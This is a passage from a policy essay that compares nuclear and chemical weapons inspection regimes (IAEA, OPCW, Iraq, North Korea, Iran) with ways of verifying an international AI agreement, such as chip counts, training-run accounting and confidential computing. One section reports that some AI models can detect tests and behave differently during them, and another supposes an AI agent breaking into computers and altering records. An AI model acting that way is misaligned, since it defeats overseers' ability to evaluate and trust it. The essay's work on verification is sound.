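If the standard deviation is 8 kg, measurements will show a gain or loss larger than that in about one year in three, even when nothing has been taken. To have no more than one false alarm in twenty years, staff would have to set the alarm at about 13 kg. A government that took 8 kg would then have roughly a three-in-four chance of escaping notice. Inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it only if it took about 26 kg, enough for three bombs.

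Taking stock every month would help detect a sudden theft. The plant handles about 67 kg a month, so the measurement error falls to 0.7 kg and a missing 8 kg would be obvious. But a government could take 0.7 kg each month and have 8 kg by the end of the year. Random errors partly cancel over twelve months, which would help expose such a slow theft, but errors from a badly calibrated instrument add up because they are all in the same direction.

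In 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai plant had separated 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than calculated, about 3 per cent of the total. Officials later traced most of the difference to waste and radioactive decay, and nobody found evidence of diversion. Accounting alone could not have ruled out diversion, because the same shortfall would have appeared if someone had taken 25 significant quantities of plutonium.

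### Seals, cameras and visits

Inspectors therefore also watch the material between measurements. They seal containers so that any opening will show, and install cameras in storage rooms and at exits. The aim is an unbroken record of where the material has been, which the agency calls continuity of knowledge. If a container's seal is intact, inspectors can rely on last year's measurement of its contents. If the record has a gap, they must measure again, and they may never learn what happened during the gap.

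How often IAEA inspectors visit depends on how quickly a government could turn the nuclear material at a site into bomb parts. The agency estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form, one to three weeks for pure compounds, one to three months for spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. So inspectors check the most dangerous material about once a month, while a yearly check may be enough for fresh reactor fuel.

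A government can reject individual IAEA inspectors, and Iran barred several of the most experienced ones in September 2023. For routine visits, the agency's model safeguards agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or highly enriched uranium and a week at most others, but inspectors can make some visits unannounced. They compare the operator's records with the reports sent to the agency in Vienna. They count items, measure a random selection with radiation detectors and send samples to the agency's laboratory outside the city. They check the seals and collect the camera recordings.

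The agency's glossary lists the tricks that inspectors look for. An operator might replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, overstate the amount lost as waste, or borrow material from another plant until the inspectors leave. Inspectors counter the borrowing by visiting both plants on the same day.

### Who decides what a finding means

In Vienna, analysts compare the inspectors' results with the state's reports, satellite images, trade records and scientific publications. Once a year, the staff draw a conclusion about each state and report it to the Board of Governors, which consists of 35 member states. Most discrepancies turn out to be clerical errors, and an exchange of letters resolves them.

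The director-general of the IAEA reports unresolved problems to the board, whose member governments decide whether the state has broken its agreement. They decide by a simple majority of those voting, and no member has a veto. If the board finds non-compliance, the IAEA Statute requires it to inform all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The board can cut off the agency's technical help or ask for the return of what it has supplied. Only the Security Council can authorise force or impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and any permanent member can veto either measure.

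This division protects the inspectors to some extent, because they state facts and leave the accusation to governments. It also means that a correct finding may have no consequences.

### Iraq in 1991

A state's declaration is correct if the material it lists is where the state says it is, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Accounting, seals and cameras mainly test correctness. Completeness is harder to test, because inspectors must search for something without knowing where it is or whether it exists.

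Before 1991 the IAEA put nearly all its effort into checking that states' declarations were correct. Its inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year, checked the declared reactor fuel and found none missing. Iraqi scientists were secretly working on uranium enrichment in other buildings there, which inspectors did not routinely enter because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them.

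After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. In June 1991 an IAEA team near Fallujah photographed trucks carrying away calutrons, large machines for separating uranium isotopes, while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. That September another team found documents on bomb design in Baghdad and spent four days in a car park because Iraqi officials would not let them leave with the papers.

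The agency had these powers in Iraq only because Iraq had lost a war. South Africa, by contrast, helped inspectors willingly. It joined the NPT in 1991 after dismantling six nuclear bombs, and it later gave the agency years of operating records and access to any site inspectors asked to see. The staff concluded that they had no reason to think South Africa's declaration was incomplete. This is weaker than concluding that the country had no hidden material, but a search for undeclared material can support little more.

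### North Korea and the refused special inspection

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single experiment in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and swabbed surfaces inside the plant. One isotope of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium shows roughly when someone last purified the plutonium. The results pointed to several rounds of separation between 1989 and 1991, and the composition of the waste did not match the plutonium North Korea had shown.

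Inspectors used the material North Korea had declared to show that its declaration was incomplete. They could not tell whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing. American satellite photographs showed two places where North Korea seemed to have hidden waste that could settle the question.

The existing agreement allowed special inspections, in which staff seek access beyond the routine sites because the information they have is inadequate. In February 1993 Hans Blix, then the agency's director-general, requested one at both places. North Korea replied that they were military sites. After the board backed Blix, North Korea announced in March that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the board voted 28 to 2, with 4 abstentions, to report North Korea to the Security Council.

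The Council asked North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions, and China abstained even on that request. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In October 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme, and the two governments put off the inspection of the waste sites until a much later stage, which they never reached. The freeze limited production for eight years, which may have justified putting off the inspection. The inspectors had detected the problem within months, but they never got the access they needed to measure it.

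The agency has not requested a special inspection since. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that, the agency later concluded, was very likely a reactor. Syria let inspectors visit once, in 2008, and then refused further visits. In 2011 the board found Syria in non-compliance, although the director-general had never asked for a special inspection.

### The Additional Protocol

In 1993, the failure in Iraq led the agency to start Programme 93+2, which was planned to last two years. Some of its proposals, such as taking environmental samples at declared plants, needed no new treaty. For those that required states to accept new obligations, the board approved a model text, the Additional Protocol, in 1997.

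A state with the protocol in force must report its uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and plans for the next ten years, as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. They can also ask to visit other places to resolve a question, and can take swabs that reveal traces of uranium long after someone has cleaned a room. The host may cover commercially sensitive equipment, provided the inspectors can still answer their question.

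These visits can work even after a long delay. In August 2020 Iran, then applying the protocol provisionally, agreed to admit inspectors to two suspected sites that it had not declared. The agency's director-general, Rafael Grossi, told the board that staff had already taken samples at one and would visit the other within weeks, according to Crisis Group. Laboratories found uranium particles in samples from both sites, and Iran never explained them to the agency's satisfaction.

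Staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can give a stronger assurance about a state that has an Additional Protocol in force. With a comprehensive safeguards agreement alone, they normally conclude only that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. If the protocol is also in force and they find no sign of undeclared nuclear activity, they can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities.

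More than 140 states have accepted the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol, but it is voluntary. Brazil and Egypt have long refused to sign one, and Iran stopped applying its own in February 2021. A government with undeclared nuclear activities can therefore avoid the inspections designed to find them, though refusing may draw attention.

### Challenge inspections and the vote to stop them

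Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, every party accepts challenge inspections when it joins. Any party can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another party's territory, declared or not, and the other party has no right to refuse. The timetable is tight:

1. The accusing government names a site and submits its evidence to the OPCW's director-general and Executive Council.
2. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.
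3. The OPCW tells the accused government which site it wants to see at least 12 hours before the inspectors land.
4. The host takes the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of landing and must give access inside within 108 hours.
5. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours, unless the host agrees to extend it.

The host can cover equipment and turn off computers. It can also limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying.

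To stop the inspection, three-quarters of all council members, or 31 of 41, must vote against it. The accuser and the accused may not vote, but the threshold stays at 31. Eleven members can therefore ensure that an inspection goes ahead by voting for it, abstaining or being absent.

If the council had to approve the inspection by a majority of its members, the accuser would need 21 votes, and every abstention would help the accused. This would make a large difference in practice, because governments often abstain rather than offend a powerful country. In March 2002 the council split 17 to 5, with 18 abstentions, over the American attempt to remove the OPCW's director-general. If a vote on a challenge inspection had split the same way, the inspection would have gone ahead under the OPCW's rule, because only five members opposed it, but would have fallen four votes short under a majority rule.

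| Procedure | Who can request it | Vote required | What is enough to block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW challenge inspection | Any party | None to proceed; 31 of 41 to stop it | 31 votes against |
| On-site inspection under the nuclear-test ban, not yet in force | Any party | 30 of 51 to approve | 22 members who oppose, abstain or stay away |
| IAEA special inspection | The director-general | None to request; a majority of those voting for the board to demand it | The state's refusal, unless the Security Council acts |
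| Investigation under the Biological Weapons Convention | Any party, through the Security Council | 9 of 15, with no veto | One permanent member |

No country has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, although OPCW staff rehearse them. One reason is that the accuser takes a large risk. It may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and several days may pass between the request and the inspectors' entry, which could be long enough to move a small laboratory. If the team finds nothing, the accused country can claim the inspection proved its innocence. The accused country can also retaliate by requesting an inspection of a sensitive site in the accuser's country.

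The United States has also weakened the rule in its domestic law. A 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty contains no such exception. Other governments can reasonably expect the president to use that power if they ask to inspect a site the United States considers sensitive.

Governments have preferred milder steps than a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned, 45 states used the convention's procedure for written questions in October 2021, and Russia replied with questions of its own. A challenge inspection would probably have achieved little in that case, since the team would have needed to know which building to enter. But no government has requested one in nearly thirty years, so the first request would look extreme, which makes each government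 more reluctant to make it.

The power may still deter some governments from hiding chemical weapons in places inspectors could reach, though there is no good way to measure this. For an AI agreement, the OPCW's voting rule is worth copying, because the United States and China could each persuade many states to abstain. It would be more useful if the staff could also start inspections, so that no government had to make the accusation alone. Regular short-notice visits to randomly chosen sites would help too, since the hosts could not treat each visit as an insult.

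### Naming who used chemical weapons in Syria

Investigators can also start from a violation's effects. The OPCW's fact-finding teams in Syria had no mandate to name the attacker, so in 2015 the Security Council set up a joint team of the UN and the OPCW to do so. In October 2017 the joint team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed several resolutions to extend the team's mandate that autumn, and it closed.

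The OPCW's members then gave the job to the organisation's own staff in the June 2018 vote, which no state could veto. In their first report, in April 2020, the staff found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on Ltamenah in three attacks in March 2017.

The investigators reached this conclusion even though the Syrian government refused to admit them. They interviewed witnesses abroad and examined bomb fragments and medical records. They also compared impurities in sarin from the attacks with the chemicals that Syria had handed over for destruction in 2014. They could make this comparison only because Syria had declared those chemicals and inspectors had taken samples of them.

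This weakens the premise that staff must always be able to see for themselves. An attack leaves victims and residues that the accused government cannot fully control. The same methods would have been much less useful for finding Syria's undeclared stocks, because weapons in storage leave no such evidence.

In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's right to vote, by 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions. The penalty was mild compared with the offence, but it was the organisation's first of its kind. President Assad's government never admitted the chemical attacks. After it fell in December 2024, the new authorities let OPCW staff visit suspected sites that the old government had not declared.

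### What inspectors lost in Iran

The IAEA's dispute with Iran began over whether Iran had declared all its nuclear material (completeness), and after the attacks of June 2025 inspectors could no longer verify the material it had declared (correctness) either. For years they had asked about uranium traces at places Iran had never declared. In May 2025 the agency's staff reported that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations but found no evidence of a current secret programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June.

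The agency stopped its inspections when the bombing began, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with it. That September, Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities by November. They had not returned to the bombed ones. On 20 November the board asked for a full account of Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day.

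American and Israeli forces attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the inspectors again stopped work. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, three of which are units of the Bushehr power station. Staff inspected Bushehr in early June and again in September. They had no access to any facility between the June board meeting and the September report, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States.

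In June 2026 the agency knew that the attacks of June 2025 had not damaged 10 of the other 19 facilities. Danger to inspectors can explain why Iran kept them away from a collapsed tunnel, but it less easily explains why they could not enter an intact research reactor in Tehran. Iran had argued in early February, before the second round of attacks, that the earlier strikes and continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

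### What the agency could still establish

The IAEA's staff still had the last figures from before the war. The agency estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran held 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60 per cent material and calculated the other 8 kg from operating records. The 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kg as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, so Iran had enough for 10 to 11 bombs if it enriched the material further.

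Commercial satellite photographs showed damage to the entrance buildings at the Natanz enrichment plant in March 2026 and, earlier that year, regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels near Isfahan, where Iran had stored its highly enriched uranium. The agency believes that more than 200 kg of the uranium remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. But a satellite photograph of a truck does not show whether it is carrying uranium or building materials.

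The bombing made an existing gap in the agency's knowledge much worse. Iran had declared a fourth enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the agency did not know its exact location. Inspectors cancelled their first visit there, planned for June 2025, because of the war. They also did not know how many centrifuges Iran had, because they had not been to the workshops that make them since February 2021. Crisis Group quotes Grossi as warning the board, well before the war, that lack of access to monitoring equipment was undermining continuity of knowledge.

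The International Atomic Energy Agency reported in November 2026 that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, as quoted in Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency chose the double negative deliberately, because its staff had no evidence either way about whether Iran had diverted the uranium. Nobody had checked the uranium for 17 months, and once fully enriched it can be made into metal for a bomb within weeks.

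### Where detecting ends and enforcing begins

The board took another 15 months after its finding to report Iran to the Security Council. The four Western governments acknowledged that the Statute made this report mandatory, and said the board had repeatedly deferred it to give Iran time. When they asked for the vote in September 2026, they said Grossi and his staff "have done their job". According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the resolution passed despite opposition from Russia, China and Niger, but the Council was not expected to act because Russia and China can veto any action.

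In October the UN Security Council voted to hear IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi, with 11 members in favour, Russia and China against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Russia and China could not block the discussion because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. Grossi repeated his request for access, and Iran did not grant it.

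Governments had already tried a way around the veto. When they lifted UN sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, they agreed that a participant could bring them back unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The action would go ahead by default, as with the OPCW's challenge inspection. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later because nobody had the votes to stop them. Russia and China refused to recognise the result, and the rule did not get inspectors into any buildings.

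The strikes were a more direct form of enforcement than any resolution. They wrecked or badly damaged Iran's three main enrichment plants, and supporters can argue that this delayed a bomb by more than inspections would have. They also ended regular checks on the uranium, part of which probably survived. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the 60 per cent stockpile likely survived. Nobody can yet say whether the delay was worth the loss of information, because that depends on where the uranium is.

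The attacks also damaged the inspectors' standing in Iran. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) describes how Iran responded by accusing Grossi of bias. On 29 November 2026 Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). But Grossi had told the board on the first day of the war that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, and had reminded it of earlier resolutions by the agency's members that treat such attacks as violations of the UN Charter.

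Eslami's complaint still has some force. A government that declares its sites tells every member of the organisation where they are, including any member that may later bomb them. Ten days earlier, the United States had joined Britain, France and Germany in accusing Iran of "stonewalling" over sites that the United States had helped to bomb (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran can use this as an excuse, but another state deciding whether to admit inspectors could conclude in good faith that declaring its sites would make them easier to attack.

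Governments can reduce that risk by promising not to attack declared sites. India and Pakistan signed such an agreement in 1988. They have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every January since 1992, including in years when their armies were fighting.

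## What inspectors could check in AI

India and Pakistan can exchange lists of nuclear facilities because both know what belongs on them. Governments negotiating an AI agreement would first have to decide what to list. The most likely candidates are chips, data centres, training runs, model evaluations and incidents. In a training run, thousands of chips process data for weeks or months and adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. An evaluation tests what the model can do and how it tends to act.

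| Subject of the rule | What a state would declare | How staff could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Number, type, owner and location | Compare factory and sales records with a count on site |
| Data centres | Address, operator, power supply and equipment | Visits, cameras and satellite images |
| Training runs | The model, the chips used, the dates, the code and the data | Repeat part of the computation and check that declared work accounts for the chips' time |
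| Model evaluations | The model, the tests and the results | Run the tests again on the same model |
| Incidents | What the system did, when, and whom it affected | Compare the developer's records with the victim's and interview employees |

### Chips and data centres

Chips are the easiest of these to check, because inspectors can count them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reviewed earlier research and consulted experts on how the United States and China might check on each other. They found a way to locate chips with existing technology, even assuming that a government might spend billions of dollars on secretly breaking the agreement. Governments register their chips and data centres, inspectors visit to confirm that a random sample of the chips is there, and cameras then record whether any leave.

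Inspectors could check a small random sample of chips. If a data centre declares 100,000 chips and 1 per cent of them are missing, inspectors who look for 300 chosen at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding that at least one is missing. They would need a larger sample to have the same chance of detecting a smaller loss.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few factories make them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies make the fast memory these chips need. Staff could therefore record each chip at the factory and track it to a data centre.

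Millions of AI chips are already in use, and nobody has a complete list. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but could place only 15 per cent of the total, about 3 million, in a particular facility. Epoch worked from public sources and looked only for large sites, so inspectors with a legal right to see sales records should do better.

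Koopmanschap and Barten also compared eight proposals for enforcing an AI agreement. Most of the measures apply to sites that inspectors already know about, and fewer are designed to find undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared sites to fail first as violations come to require less computing power. The IAEA also had difficulty finding undeclared sites in Iraq before 1991. Chips may be even harder to find, because from a distance they look like other computer equipment. Scher and Thiergart therefore advise tracking chips from the factory and searching for secret buildings as a supplement.

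Export controls could be used to test some of these checks without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates remote video inspections, including tours in which an auditor directs the camera, as relatively established, though intrusive. Audits of how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer are still new. A trial would show whether the methods work between a seller and a buyer, but it would show less about whether rivals would cooperate, because a treaty inspectorate can't put pressure on a government the way a seller can by refusing a buyer's next order.

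*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes inspection visits to data centres as "currently deployable" but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

### Training runs

Once inspectors have counted a country's chips, they know what it could train, but they still have to find out what it did train. The fullest study of this problem is a working paper from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. For it, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 specialists in fields such as computer security, chips and international relations. They adapted an IAEA framework and arrived at four questions:

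1. Did the developer train and use its models in the way it declared?
2. Do the declared models, data and code comply with the rules?
3. Does the declared work account for everything the known data centres did?
4. Does the country have any undeclared data centres or large scattered collections of chips?

If inspectors can answer all four questions satisfactorily, the country cannot have broken the rules on a large scale. All four checks need to be strong, because a government that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest. The study covers only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Inspectors probably could not verify rules on smaller projects without intruding on ordinary computer users.

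Inspectors can answer the third question with a calculation much like the IAEA's for plutonium. Suppose they are checking 90 days of activity at a data centre with 10,000 chips. The most the chips could have worked is 10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million chip-hours. If confirmed training, customer use and idle time account for 20 million, 1.6 million are unexplained, enough to keep all 10,000 chips busy for nearly seven days. If a prohibited training run would take at least 5 million chip-hours on those chips, the unexplained chip-hours are too few for one.

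The sum depends on accurate figures for declared work, so inspectors would choose parts of a declared training run and repeat them to see whether they get the same result. They would need a shared computing facility that neither side could use to steal the other's secrets, and none exists yet.

Baker and colleagues describe six separate sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with employees, and national intelligence. In principle each could support a full check on its own, so inspectors could still verify compliance if one failed. But states could get around the technical ones until researchers have developed them much further. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, though nobody knows how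 well they would work against a determined government.

An inspector may learn more from an hour with an engineer than from walking through a data centre and seeing racks of identical machines. A right to interview employees in private, and protection for whistleblowers, could therefore be worth as much in an AI treaty as a right to enter buildings.

Scher and Thiergart said that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before anyone could use them. They expected chips that securely report their own location to take at least two years. They thought engineers could design and test one type of tamper-proof enclosure, with its own security processor, in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Almost two years later, in August 2026, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, still listed verification among the technologies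 the American government should speed up.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence at the link between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors would have one point to monitor for a whole cluster of chips. The method supplies raw evidence for checking declared work but does not address undeclared chips.

Both broad studies are surveys and designs, not field trials. Scher and Thiergart also assume strong political support for an agreement. They are probably right that access can replace some of the missing technology, since a permanent team of inspectors with cameras can do some of what a secure chip would do. But governments that would not admit such a team will have to wait for the technology.

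### Incidents

An AI incident often has a victim who can report it, as chemical attacks in Syria did. If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, inspectors can compare the company's records with those held by the developer and the cloud provider that ran the model. The developer's records may be unreliable, as they were after the attack on Hugging Face, but an agent would find it harder to alter records at three organisations than at one.

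Baker and colleagues suggest making cloud companies and host governments responsible for reporting violations they could reasonably be expected to notice. Secretariat staff would then not always have to prove that a government ordered a violation. They could instead ask when its officials learned of the violation and why they did not report it.

American developers are about to produce some records that inspectors would want. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that companies in its voluntary AI accord had agreed to hire an external auditor of model safety by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will choose and pay the auditors, and the White House announced no arrangement for sharing the results with other governments.

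### Which IAEA methods would work for AI

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI version of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to assess a state, and rated them on technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, political support and the time required.

The IAEA's database of public information got the highest rating. Its software searches news, company announcements, scientific articles and social media twice a day and tags each item by country and facility, and analysts then check the results. Any research group with enough money could build a similar database for AI without permission from a government or company. Voluntary reporting got a medium rating. States already give the IAEA trade data beyond what their agreements require, and AI companies publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and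 risks, but a company can stop publishing them whenever it likes.

Krawec thinks itemised inventories transfer less well to AI. A nuclear plant must list all its material, and a data centre could list all its hardware, but Krawec gives this measure a low rating because no authority exists to demand the list. Scher and Thiergart rate a chip registry as highly feasible within a year. The two ratings are compatible because Krawec counts the missing institution as an obstacle, while Scher and Thiergart assume that governments want an agreement. Creating a secretariat with the right to demand inventories would remove most of Krawec's objection.

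The agency's measurements of nuclear material would be harder to replace. Inspectors can sample traces of nuclear work long after it ends, but a chip keeps no such trace of a finished training run. With the tools that transfer most easily, staff could collect what companies and journalists have chosen to publish. This would be a cheap and useful start, but it would rarely catch a government that was trying to hide something.

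### Judging what a model can do

The strongest objection to an AI inspectorate modelled on the IAEA is that its findings would depend on the inspectors' skill. An inspector who weighs plutonium gets the same reading however good the country's physicists are. Testing an AI model requires getting it to show what it can do, and an unskilled tester may get a poor performance from a very capable model. Tests can therefore prove that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one.

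Inspectors have no test for AI comparable to the one built for the 1987 missile treaty. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the banned Soviet SS-20 missile looked identical to the permitted SS-25 but had a different warhead. Specialists built a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons they gave off. Researchers are trying to work out from an AI model's internal structure what it can do and is inclined to do, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept.

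*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) takes the objection further, arguing that overseers can no longer independently evaluate a system once it is more capable than they are. Rost compared six ways of overseeing technology, from rules on sentencing software in American courts to the IAEA and AI companies' voluntary commitments, and all six assume that overseers can make such evaluations. Some recent models can already detect tests and behave differently during them, and Rost thinks that even full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this. The comparison relies on one person's ratings of six cases, and Rost concedes that weak institutions might explain the pattern in those ratings as well as capable systems do.

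The OPCW sends chemical samples to at least two approved national laboratories and compares the results. A small AI secretariat could use national AI safety institutes in the same way, so it would not need a large testing department. Agreement between institutes in rival countries would be hard to dismiss, but comparing results would not help if a model could mislead every institute. Britain's institute has already taken part in a pilot of confidential model evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology.

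Inspectors could also be given wider access. A tax inspector can check a company's books without being able to run the company, and AI inspectors could read the training records, watch the developer's own tests and question the people who ran them. The developer would have to demonstrate that its model was safe, and inspectors would only have to judge the demonstration. But the most thorough access is not yet possible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a four-level scheme for auditing AI in which the highest level includes short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception. The scheme's designers say this level is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

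The third answer avoids the problem by having inspectors check hardware. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Baker's earlier argument that checks on AI could become about as manageable as checks on nuclear weapons if they concentrate on things like chips and governments develop the methods in advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that a finished model is only software, but creating it takes extremely expensive equipment and a great deal of energy. The same study notes that the first IAEA safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, so an AI inspectorate could also begin with a narrow task.

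The hardware answer is the most convincing of the three, because inspectors can count chips without being as skilled as the developer. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Baker and colleagues admit that nobody has worked out how to turn a goal such as preventing harmful abilities into a technical rule. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that people can change a published model in dangerous ways with very little computing power. Such changes fall far below thresholds like the one in EU law, which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

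A treaty could set binding limits on chips and training runs, which inspectors can count. It could also require developers to act when a test reveals a dangerous ability, without giving them any new rights when a test finds none.

### Keeping the rules up to date

Rules on AI will go out of date much faster than rules on plutonium. The IAEA has been able to keep its significant quantity for plutonium at 8 kg for decades because the physics doesn't change. In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February, o3 in April, GPT-5 in August and GPT-5.1 in November. Fist and colleagues say that AI capabilities are doubling every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity.

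Treaty bodies are slow even when members agree. After someone used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed in October to add this family of chemicals to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. Members approved the change in November 2019, and it took effect in June 2020. The process took nearly 20 months from the proposal, even though it was the convention's fast procedure for technical changes, which no parliament has to ratify.

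At the rates Fist and colleagues give, software capabilities grow about sevenfold in 20 months and cyber capabilities sixteenfold. The ozone treaty's adjustment procedure takes at least a year, and the IAEA took six years after the discoveries in Iraq to agree on the text of the Additional Protocol.

A limit on computing power would become outdated during this delay even if nobody broke it. Suppose that each year better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given ability. A limit that was right when it was proposed would be about three times too high after 20 months.

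Staff must therefore make the decisions that cannot wait for the next meeting. They would need authority to update the list of chips that count under the treaty, the form states use to declare their training runs, the tests staff use and the equipment they bring to a site, and to choose which sites to visit. None of these decisions changes what a state has promised, and most require technical knowledge that few delegates have.

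Governments will want to set the computing limit themselves because it determines which companies come under the treaty, but an annual vote may come too late. They could fix a range and let staff move the limit within it, with each change taking effect after 60 days unless a majority of members objected. The scope of the treaty, the right of access and the penalties for refusing access should stay in the text that parliaments ratify, because an inspectorate that could extend its own powers would confirm the fears of governments that oppose international regulation.

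Even modest technical rules can cause disputes if a state can claim it never properly accepted them. Iran accepted the IAEA's rule on early notice of new nuclear plants in 2003 and renounced it in 2007. The agency replied that Iran could not renounce the rule on its own, and the two still disagree. An AI treaty should state clearly that rule changes made by the staff bind every member.

### Trade secrets and military computers

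An inspector at a nuclear plant may learn how a machine works but cannot take it away. An AI company's most valuable secret is the file containing its model's weights, and anyone who copies that file can run the model on other chips. Baker and colleagues still want developers to declare weights, code and data, because inspectors need them to check that a training run took place as described.

Their solution is to let computers examine this material without showing it to the inspectors. One technique, called Confidential Computing, uses protected areas inside a chip:

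1. The developer supplies its model and the inspectors supply their tests, both encrypted.
2. Both sides read the program that will run the tests and approve it.
3. The chip decrypts the material internally and runs only the approved program.
4. The chip releases a signed result, which may be no more than "pass" or "fail".

The technique prevents the developer from seeing the questions and preparing for them, and prevents the inspectors from copying the model. It serves the same purpose as the shroud over a New START warhead. Several chip companies already offer versions of it, and the British pilot used some of them. But Baker and colleagues, as well as Scher and Thiergart, doubt that current chips could withstand attack by a well-resourced government. The alternative is a small computer centre, guarded by both sides, that could take in a lot of data but let out only the conclusions.

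The location of a data centre is less sensitive than its contents. Baker and colleagues note that a list of sites could help an enemy choose targets, but that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Each could retaliate if the other attacked. Countries that cannot retaliate may want a promise like the one between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear facilities.

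Governments will be most protective of computers that serve their armed forces and intelligence agencies. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that there are workable ways to check compliance with international AI agreements, but that detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices face severe political obstacles. The understanding between Trump and Xi on human control of military decisions would be especially hard to check, because inspectors would have to be in command posts during a crisis.

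Large data centres are an easier case, since inspectors could count the chips in a military one without learning what they compute. Exempting military data centres would leave a serious gap, because the same chips can plan an army's supplies or train a frontier model. A treaty could instead let a government close a site to all checks except the count, and then treat every chip inside as if it were training a model all year. The government could keep its work there secret, but the chips would use up part of its allowance, which would give it a reason to keep closed sites small.

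## Bodies founded or proposed for AI, compared

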